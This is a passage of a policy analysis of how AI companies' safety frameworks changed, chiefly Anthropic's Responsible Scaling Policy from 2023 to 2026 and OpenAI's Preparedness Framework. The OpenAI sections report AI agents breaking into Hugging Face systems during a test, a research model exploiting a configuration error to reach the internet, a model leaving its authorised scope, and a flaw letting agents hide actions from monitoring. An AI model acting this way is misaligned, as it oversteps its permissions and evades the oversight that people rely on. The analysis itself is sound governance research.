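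A company's overall grade is a poor guide to whether it has retained its commitments. Anthropic received a C+ in the winter 2025 edition of the index and again in July 2026, although it had dropped its unilateral pause commitment in between. The grade combines dozens of indicators, so it may not change when a company drops one commitment.

The methods' results agree most closely on particular changes. Both show that Meta's framework became fuller while its strongest promise became weaker. The experts concluded that Meta had retreated on pausing, and Zhu coded its move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" as a weakening. But Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in the index, and the institute credited it with more detail on identifying risks, which is consistent with the 57 commitments Meta added.

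The three studies are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Zhu used examples from Stelling and colleagues, including the lost "2x" figure, to calibrate the coding. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the framework grades, though its own panel did the grading. If SaferAI had misread a passage, the mistake could have affected the other two studies. But the individual findings are based on published wording, so readers can check them directly.

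### What changed wording says about conduct

Zhu would count deleting a promise to hire outside testers as a weakening, even if the company kept hiring them. Comparing versions of a framework also does not reveal when a company breaks a promise that remains in the text. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

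The Future of Life Institute also tries to assess conduct, and its grades for risk assessment cover tests that companies have carried out. But it cannot verify most of what companies tell it and assumes that their official reports are true. It left some important practices out of its index, such as spending to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

The institute's questionnaire did produce one useful fact about conduct, OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Comparing framework versions would not have revealed this, and the institute learned it only because OpenAI chose to answer.

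## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

The pause commitment, the competitor clause and the security standard for model weights in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, largely determine how much the policy can burden the company. Anthropic loosened all three between October 2024 and February 2026.

### Version 1.0 and its emergency exception

Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy on September 19, 2023, to manage the risk that its models would directly cause large-scale devastation. In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and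 survive without human help.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level a model was about to reach. It would test each model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that a model whose effective compute grew fourfold between tests would still be below the real danger level.

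If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause and study the model. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could resume only after writing a new test and amending the policy. If the danger was real, it first had to define the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

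Anthropic judged for itself whether a test had been too cautious, so the pause was never automatic. But it also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. That was a more direct response to the temptation Kydland and Prescott described than most promises are, because a company that has budgeted for lost revenue gains less by breaking its word.

The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the state was stopped, and where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would present its case publicly as far as possible.

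Anthropic did not treat ordinary competition as an excuse for adding to the danger. In a footnote on how to measure whether a model does so, it refused to count other companies' language models as part of the existing background. "Just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk", it wrote, did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to secure model weights so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could not steal them without significant expense. Anthropic had to have these measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model.

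### Version 2.0 widens the exception

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks named in the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models much riskier. Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, relaxed two of the rules involved by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the short interval had produced rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin reliably.

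In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the pause but added steps before it. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also would not train an equally capable or stronger model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

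The competitor clause changed much more. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the total danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

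The exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, so an ordinary commercial rival could trigger it. Anthropic also no longer had to consult governments first. The reasoning conflicted with the footnote in version 1.0, because other companies' dangerous models could now justify accepting more danger from Anthropic's own.

Readers could easily have missed this clause, which was in a footnote to the paragraph on how to amend the policy. It did not appear in the changelog, which covered only what Anthropic considered the most notable changes. Anthropic opened the changelog by assuring readers that it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

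The security standard also became narrower. Version 1.0 aimed to make theft expensive even for states, but ASL-3 in version 2.0 did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic described this change as clarifying which attackers were in scope.

Version 2.1, from March 2025, added thresholds for more dangerous abilities but left the safeguards for them mostly undefined. This makes it hard for an outsider to check a promise to pause until those safeguards are ready. The new version also dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, and Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog.

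### The security standard in version 2.2

Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, changed which Anthropic employees the security standard required protection against. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time later that month.

In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. The previous wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have continuing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insider risk, meaning people without such access. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard without protecting the weights against the employees best placed to steal them.

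Anthropic explained in the changelog that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft of the model's weights, which few employees were capable of. For models that automate AI research, it thought the danger came mostly from sabotage by the models themselves.

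These are serious arguments, but one successful thief could put the weights online, where many people could use them without safeguards. The number of employees who could steal the weights affects how likely a theft is but has little effect on the damage it would do.

The timing can be read in more than one way. A company preparing to apply a standard for the first time will naturally discover which parts are badly drafted. That is also when it has the strongest reason to remove requirements it cannot meet, because under this policy an unmet security standard could have led to a pause. The texts do not show whether Anthropic would have failed under the earlier wording. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison and announced the change, though it called the change "a minor revision".

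### What version 3.0 made conditional

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, which separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the steps it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the second set unilaterally.

| Ability that triggers it | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
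|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; share warnings and policy advice with governments | The same argument for well-resourced attackers; security roughly at RAND's level SL4 |
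| Opportunities for highly trusted AI systems to commit sabotage with catastrophic effects | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that they will not commit such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Research into new forms of security, central logs of AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves; security roughly at SL4 |

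SL4, a level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, would protect model weights against theft by states. Version 2.2 required at least this kind of protection for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.0 uses nearly the same threshold but recommends state-level security instead of requiring it. At that point, Anthropic itself promises only to research better security and report on its progress. The recommended security would also guard against malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO", which is much stricter than the ASL-3 standard that Anthropic had narrowed nine months earlier.

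Version 3.0 also dropped the general promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The only remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and they apply only to "highly capable" models, those in the last row of the table. The next table compares how the versions treat a case where Anthropic has such a model but the safeguards are not ready.

| Position of Anthropic's rivals | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
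|---|---|---|---|
| None is close to such a model | Pause | Pause | Delay while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its required safeguards | No duty to delay |

Version 3.0 changed the competitor clause from an exception to Anthropic's duty into a condition of it. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, the pause applied unless Anthropic concluded that another developer was behaving dangerously. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, or "strong evidence" that all close rivals are careful. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

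Anthropic's third commitment about competitors is to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard a rival adopts, if it could do so at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

The rewrite removed another threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would not by itself have required a pause, because the necessary security was already in place, and Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But the rewrite, two weeks after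 the announcement, removed the requirement to show that the risks were acceptable just as it was becoming likely to apply.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old promises with duties to publish. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report that covers every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The report must assess the overall danger and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days of determining that the policy covers it.

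A Risk Report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating much of the danger. This check is stronger than the earlier one, because under versions 2.0 to 2.2 Anthropic could use that argument to lower its safeguards without the Trust's consent.

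Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether that is the case. Anthropic can therefore avoid a required review of a highly capable model by publishing a sufficiently full report, which gives it some incentive to disclose. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete copy of the report, and may publish criticism.

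The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade itself publicly against these goals but calls them "not hard commitments". It will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic also kept its annual outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, and its channels for employees to report violations.

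### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Version 3.1 took effect on April 2, 2026. Anthropic presented it as a clarification and stressed that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, even when the policy did not require it. This answered a question about what version 3.0 allowed, but gave outsiders nothing new to rely on, because a company without any policy is also free to pause.

The other main change was to the threshold for automating research. In version 3.1, Anthropic defined it as met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at roughly competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled and automation was plausibly a major reason. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, according to a footnote, because it would not necessarily double progress.

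Version 3.0 had measured progress against the years 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 also changed this baseline to the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had contributed little to the research. The new baseline is arguably better, but it is hypothetical, so it has to be estimated, and Anthropic makes the estimate. Google DeepMind had removed a fixed baseline from its own threshold seven months earlier, though Anthropic kept the requirement that progress double.

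On the same day, Anthropic reported that it had met two Roadmap goals within six weeks. One was to launch research projects on unconventional forms of security, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching a project is much easier than securing model weights, so the new goals should measure progress better.

Version 3.2, from April 29, gave the Trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the Trust. These changes partly closed the gap left by the narrow conditions for compulsory review. Version 3.3, from May 26, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It is unclear from this description whether more or fewer models would reach the new threshold. Version 3.4 followed on July 8.

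### Who must approve a change

The amendment procedure has changed less than anything else in the policy. Since version 1.0, the board has had to consult the Trust and approve every update. The rest of the procedure described earlier for version 2.2 dates from version 2.0. The Trust has never had a veto under these texts, and its new powers in version 3.2 concern reviews and briefings.

The policy originally required Anthropic to record an update in its text before implementing it. Since version 3.0, Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The board therefore replaced the pause commitment through the same process it would have used to correct a minor definition, with no waiting period or outside approval. The policy set out a careful procedure for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to train, but it did not make the pause commitment harder to remove than any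 other provision.

Anthropic has also been uneven in publishing its changes, since its list of versions has no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, the largest revision. A markup of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but a table could have shown clearly what happened to each old commitment.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

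That argument alone does not explain the rewrite, because the competitor clause in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival behaved dangerously. The other reasons in Anthropic's announcement explain more.

Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but the uncertain evidence did little to persuade governments and other companies to do the same.

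Anthropic had also expected governments to be helping by the time models reached the higher levels, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness. Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". A competitor clause does not help when no company can meet the standard. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

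Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that he emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". They also describe another argument for the change, that the old policy created a perverse incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers enormous costs or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it, and the public is misled about the risk.

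This is probably the best argument for the rewrite, and it applies to any threshold that a company judges for itself. But it also supports having an outside body judge the threshold, which would weaken the incentive as version 3.0 does while keeping the pause.

### Whether readers had reason to think the promise firm

Karnofsky described the biggest change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Critics replied that the commitment had been stronger than he described, and that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding.

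The early texts mostly support the critics. In one sentence of version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause". Elsewhere in the document, it made the commitment directly, writing "We commit to pause training" if a model's abilities were about to exceed its security measures. It also expected its ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints".

Anthropic also promoted the pause commitment to governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 put the competitor clause in a footnote on page 13.

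In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that the policy would change, and version 1.0 included a procedure for changing it. Anyone who read versions 2.0 to 2.2 in full could have found the exception. But saying that a policy will change does not warn readers that its main promise might be dropped, and Anthropic predicted in version 1.0 that most updates would be "incremental". A legislator or job applicant who relied on the opening summary could reasonably have complained.

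### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the new policy for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied the policy.

Williams and Freund's main concern was that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, such a release would have done more damage to the company's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved governments to act, and they doubt that a report disclosing high risk while justifying a release would have the same effect. They were less worried than others because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because the competitor clause had made the promise conditional.

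On balance, they thought it best for Anthropic to drop the promise openly and add other measures. The alternatives they saw were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use the exception. They thought using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added.

Their list leaves out a fourth option: keeping the promise and making the exception harder to use. Version 3.0 requires approval from the board and the Trust when Anthropic relies on comparisons with competitors, and Anthropic could have attached that requirement to the old clause. This would not have solved the problem of standards that are impossible to meet, but it would have dealt with reckless rivals while keeping the commitment to pause in every other case.

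Williams and Freund valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models, which no other leading company reports on in such a structured way. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they welcomed its commitment to match better safeguards elsewhere. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a set level of ability. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the Risk Reports.

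In early 2026, they also argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, as Anthropic's central argument holds, the company should be pressing harder for it. By the end of November, as described earlier, Dario Amodei was calling for regulators to have the power to block models, so Anthropic has moved some way towards its critics on this point.

### Pausing without a promise

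Anthropic then took some of the steps it no longer promised to take. On August 31, 2026, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for several weeks. On November 30, it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks.

These decisions refute the strongest version of the criticism, that Anthropic would never give up time or revenue for safety without a written promise. They also fit the clarification in version 3.1, which left Anthropic free to pause whenever it chose. By contrast, when Anthropic reviewed the old policy's achievements, it listed better safeguards and imitation by other companies, but no pause.

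The old promise may still have been valuable. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done in 2026 under version 2.2. It might have paused earlier or for longer, or used the competitor clause and not paused at all. Suppose a company without a promise pauses in 60% of dangerous situations, and one with a promise in 80%. The promise would then be valuable, but an observer would still see the company without one pause most of the time. Two episodes at one company are not enough to distinguish this from promises making no difference.

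The pauses were also much shorter than the ones the old policy could have required. A large company can plan around pausing part of its training for a few weeks, or going six weeks without a new product. Under version 2.2, a model that doubled the pace of AI progress would have required security against state-level thieves, which Anthropic might have needed years to achieve. A company could be quite willing to accept short pauses and still abandon a promise that might force it into a much longer one.

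As the earlier example of two developers suggests, a promise can influence others before anyone has to keep it. Rivals and legislators could not have relied on the summer pause in this way, because Anthropic had not promised to pause and was free to resume at any time. Under version 1.0, a pause to deal with a real danger had to last until the security measures were in place, so outsiders could at least have asked whether Anthropic had put them in place.

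The hardest case would be if Anthropic found in a Risk Report that the danger was high while a careless rival was close behind. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to pause in that case unless it invoked the exception. Version 3.0 allows it to proceed if it explains its reasoning. If comparisons with rivals are a major part of that reasoning, the board and the Trust must also agree.

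## Revised commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic openly dropped its pause commitment and defended the decision at length. Four other developers have also revised what they promise to do about a dangerous model, mostly with less explanation. OpenAI is the most useful case because it reached its framework's highest danger level in 2026 and then had to decide what to stop.

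### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It rated each model both without and with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

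Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the second rating, which came from repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this method flawed. The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses a tester's question may still answer someone with a good jailbreak. OpenAI can now release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders could compare the old rating with a fixed limit, but the new rule depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient.

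| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Does the changelog mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and testers are available | No |
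| Monthly risk report to leadership and the board | Yes | No | No |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | Deprioritised | Yes |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with thresholds | Dropped | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | Research category, without thresholds | Yes |
| A model copying itself and surviving unaided | Tracked, with thresholds | Research category, without thresholds | Yes |
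| Lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | No such term | Allowed on three conditions | Yes, as a clarification |

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company also argued that much of the problem needed a response from society. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that the change replaced mandatory testing with voluntary consideration. The beta version of the framework defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Society would struggle to prepare for a model with that ability if its developer was not testing for it.

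OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion partly through its Model Spec, which it can also revise. It reorganised that document in October 2026 and conceded that its current models did not fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Legal requirements have brought part of the topic back into OpenAI's frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU code, and that document covers harmful manipulation.

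Version 2 also made some rules stricter. In the beta, a model could reach the critical cyber level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can reach the threshold sooner. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI now measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each new model.

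*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on a discussion forum, welcomed the new version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, a risk the beta version had barely covered. It also noted that OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### The competitor clause and the advisory group

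OpenAI's competitor clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than that developer.

The last two conditions are stricter than Anthropic's October 2024 clause, which set no minimum based on the rival's safeguards. But a minimum set by the least careful company can be very low. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41%, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely change.

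Rivals can also affect the decision in a less visible way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments". It does this in every ordinary review, and the duty to make a public announcement does not apply. If several careless rivals have already released similar models, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient without invoking the competitor clause.

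The group can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The same wording was in the 2023 beta, although critics sometimes treat it as a retreat. OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members in both versions, but version 2 dropped the beta's requirement to consult the board of directors first. The board can still reverse a decision.

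The beta also assigned the daily work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which version 2's list of responsibilities does not mention. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, disbanding the team would not have violated the current framework.

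### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted research cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with possible internet access, then restored it case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

OpenAI then announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

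The framework arguably required more. Under version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

That update had not come by September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and still linked to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI set out the required safeguards in the announcement instead of in an updated framework. They had to stop malicious users and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

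OpenAI can argue that it had therefore specified a Critical standard, since version 2 does not state where it must do so. A critic can answer that a company that defines the standard while preparing a model for release is likely to choose one the model can meet. Results from tests that OpenAI ran itself give its case some support. In simulated versions of the July test, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59%.

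In a second incident, on September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

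| What OpenAI did | What version 2 required | Who appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident | A review of safeguards that were not working as expected | Management |
| Pause of Astra work below the new security standard, from August 7 | Extra safeguards in development for a model forecast to reach Critical; a halt at Critical until OpenAI specified the standard | The framework, at least in part |
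| Largest reinforcement learning run held until August 28 | The same, if OpenAI expected the resulting model to be Critical | Probably both |
| 11-day pause from September 20 | Sufficient safeguards during development, if the model was Critical | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Sufficient safeguards before release, if the model was High or Critical | Unclear |

The first row is the clearest example. When OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, version 2 commits it only to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Management went further by stopping the training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains the later decisions by referring to the company's "safety standards" and does not cite a clause that required those decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra might have failed a formal review under the framework, or executives might have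 shelved it before one took place.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these pauses caused great expense and delay, and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the work it monitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites its training pause as a choice it made without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its competitor clause.

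OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training. It restarted on October 1, after using teams of AI agents to attack its new defences and fixing the flaws they found. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

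### The promised rewrite

On August 18, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". One reason is probably that version 2 focuses on what models can do, while the July incident involved models acting without permission. In April 2025, OpenAI had placed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, the capabilities most closely related to that incident, among its research categories. Version 2 did require a report on misalignment safeguards for High models, so the company had not ignored the danger.

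No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI has instead described its new practices in a series of posts. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was working on a framework to codify this. By November it had introduced safety cases and a safety review before each stage of development, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

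Several of these practices are stricter than version 2, but they are spread across posts that mix description with promises, so readers would struggle to tell which ones OpenAI has committed to keep. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI had already narrowed a promise made during the same period. On September 12, chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-level access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will get model checkpoints, source code and training data. But none can read the company's Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher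 quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. Apollo's terms protect its independence in one respect. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The article welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

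At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level of ability. This would restore something like the fixed limits of 2023, but for every developer. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The proposal would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist concedes is hard to compare between companies.

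### Google DeepMind: from "would" to "may"

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, committed the company to one of two responses if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. It "would put on hold further deployment or development", or it would adopt extra protocols, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching a dangerous level without safeguards.

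Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 4, 2025, made a pause less certain. If safeguards were insufficient, the company's response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols, reasoning that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later and attracted much more criticism, perhaps because it had promised more firmly to pause.

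The same version was stricter about release, requiring a company governance body to approve the safety case for any model with a critical capability before Google DeepMind made it generally available. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research. This closed an important gap, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. Version 3.0 also loosened the threshold for such models, as described earlier.

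How strict an internal review is depends on the people conducting it. A governance body could reject a safety case and delay a launch for months, or accept a weak one, and the company would have followed its framework either way. The original promise to pause work would have been easier for outsiders to check.

### Meta: from withholding a model to guarding it

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help with such an attack without making it possible on its own, the instruction was "Do not release", though Meta could release the model later if it reduced the risk to a moderate level.

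In the 2026 version, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model to "Deploy with mitigations". The outcome may sometimes be the same, since a model that Meta would once have released only after protections reduced its risk to moderate might now be released with identical protections. But under the old wording, Meta withheld the model until someone showed that the risk had fallen, whereas release is now the default, subject to conditions.

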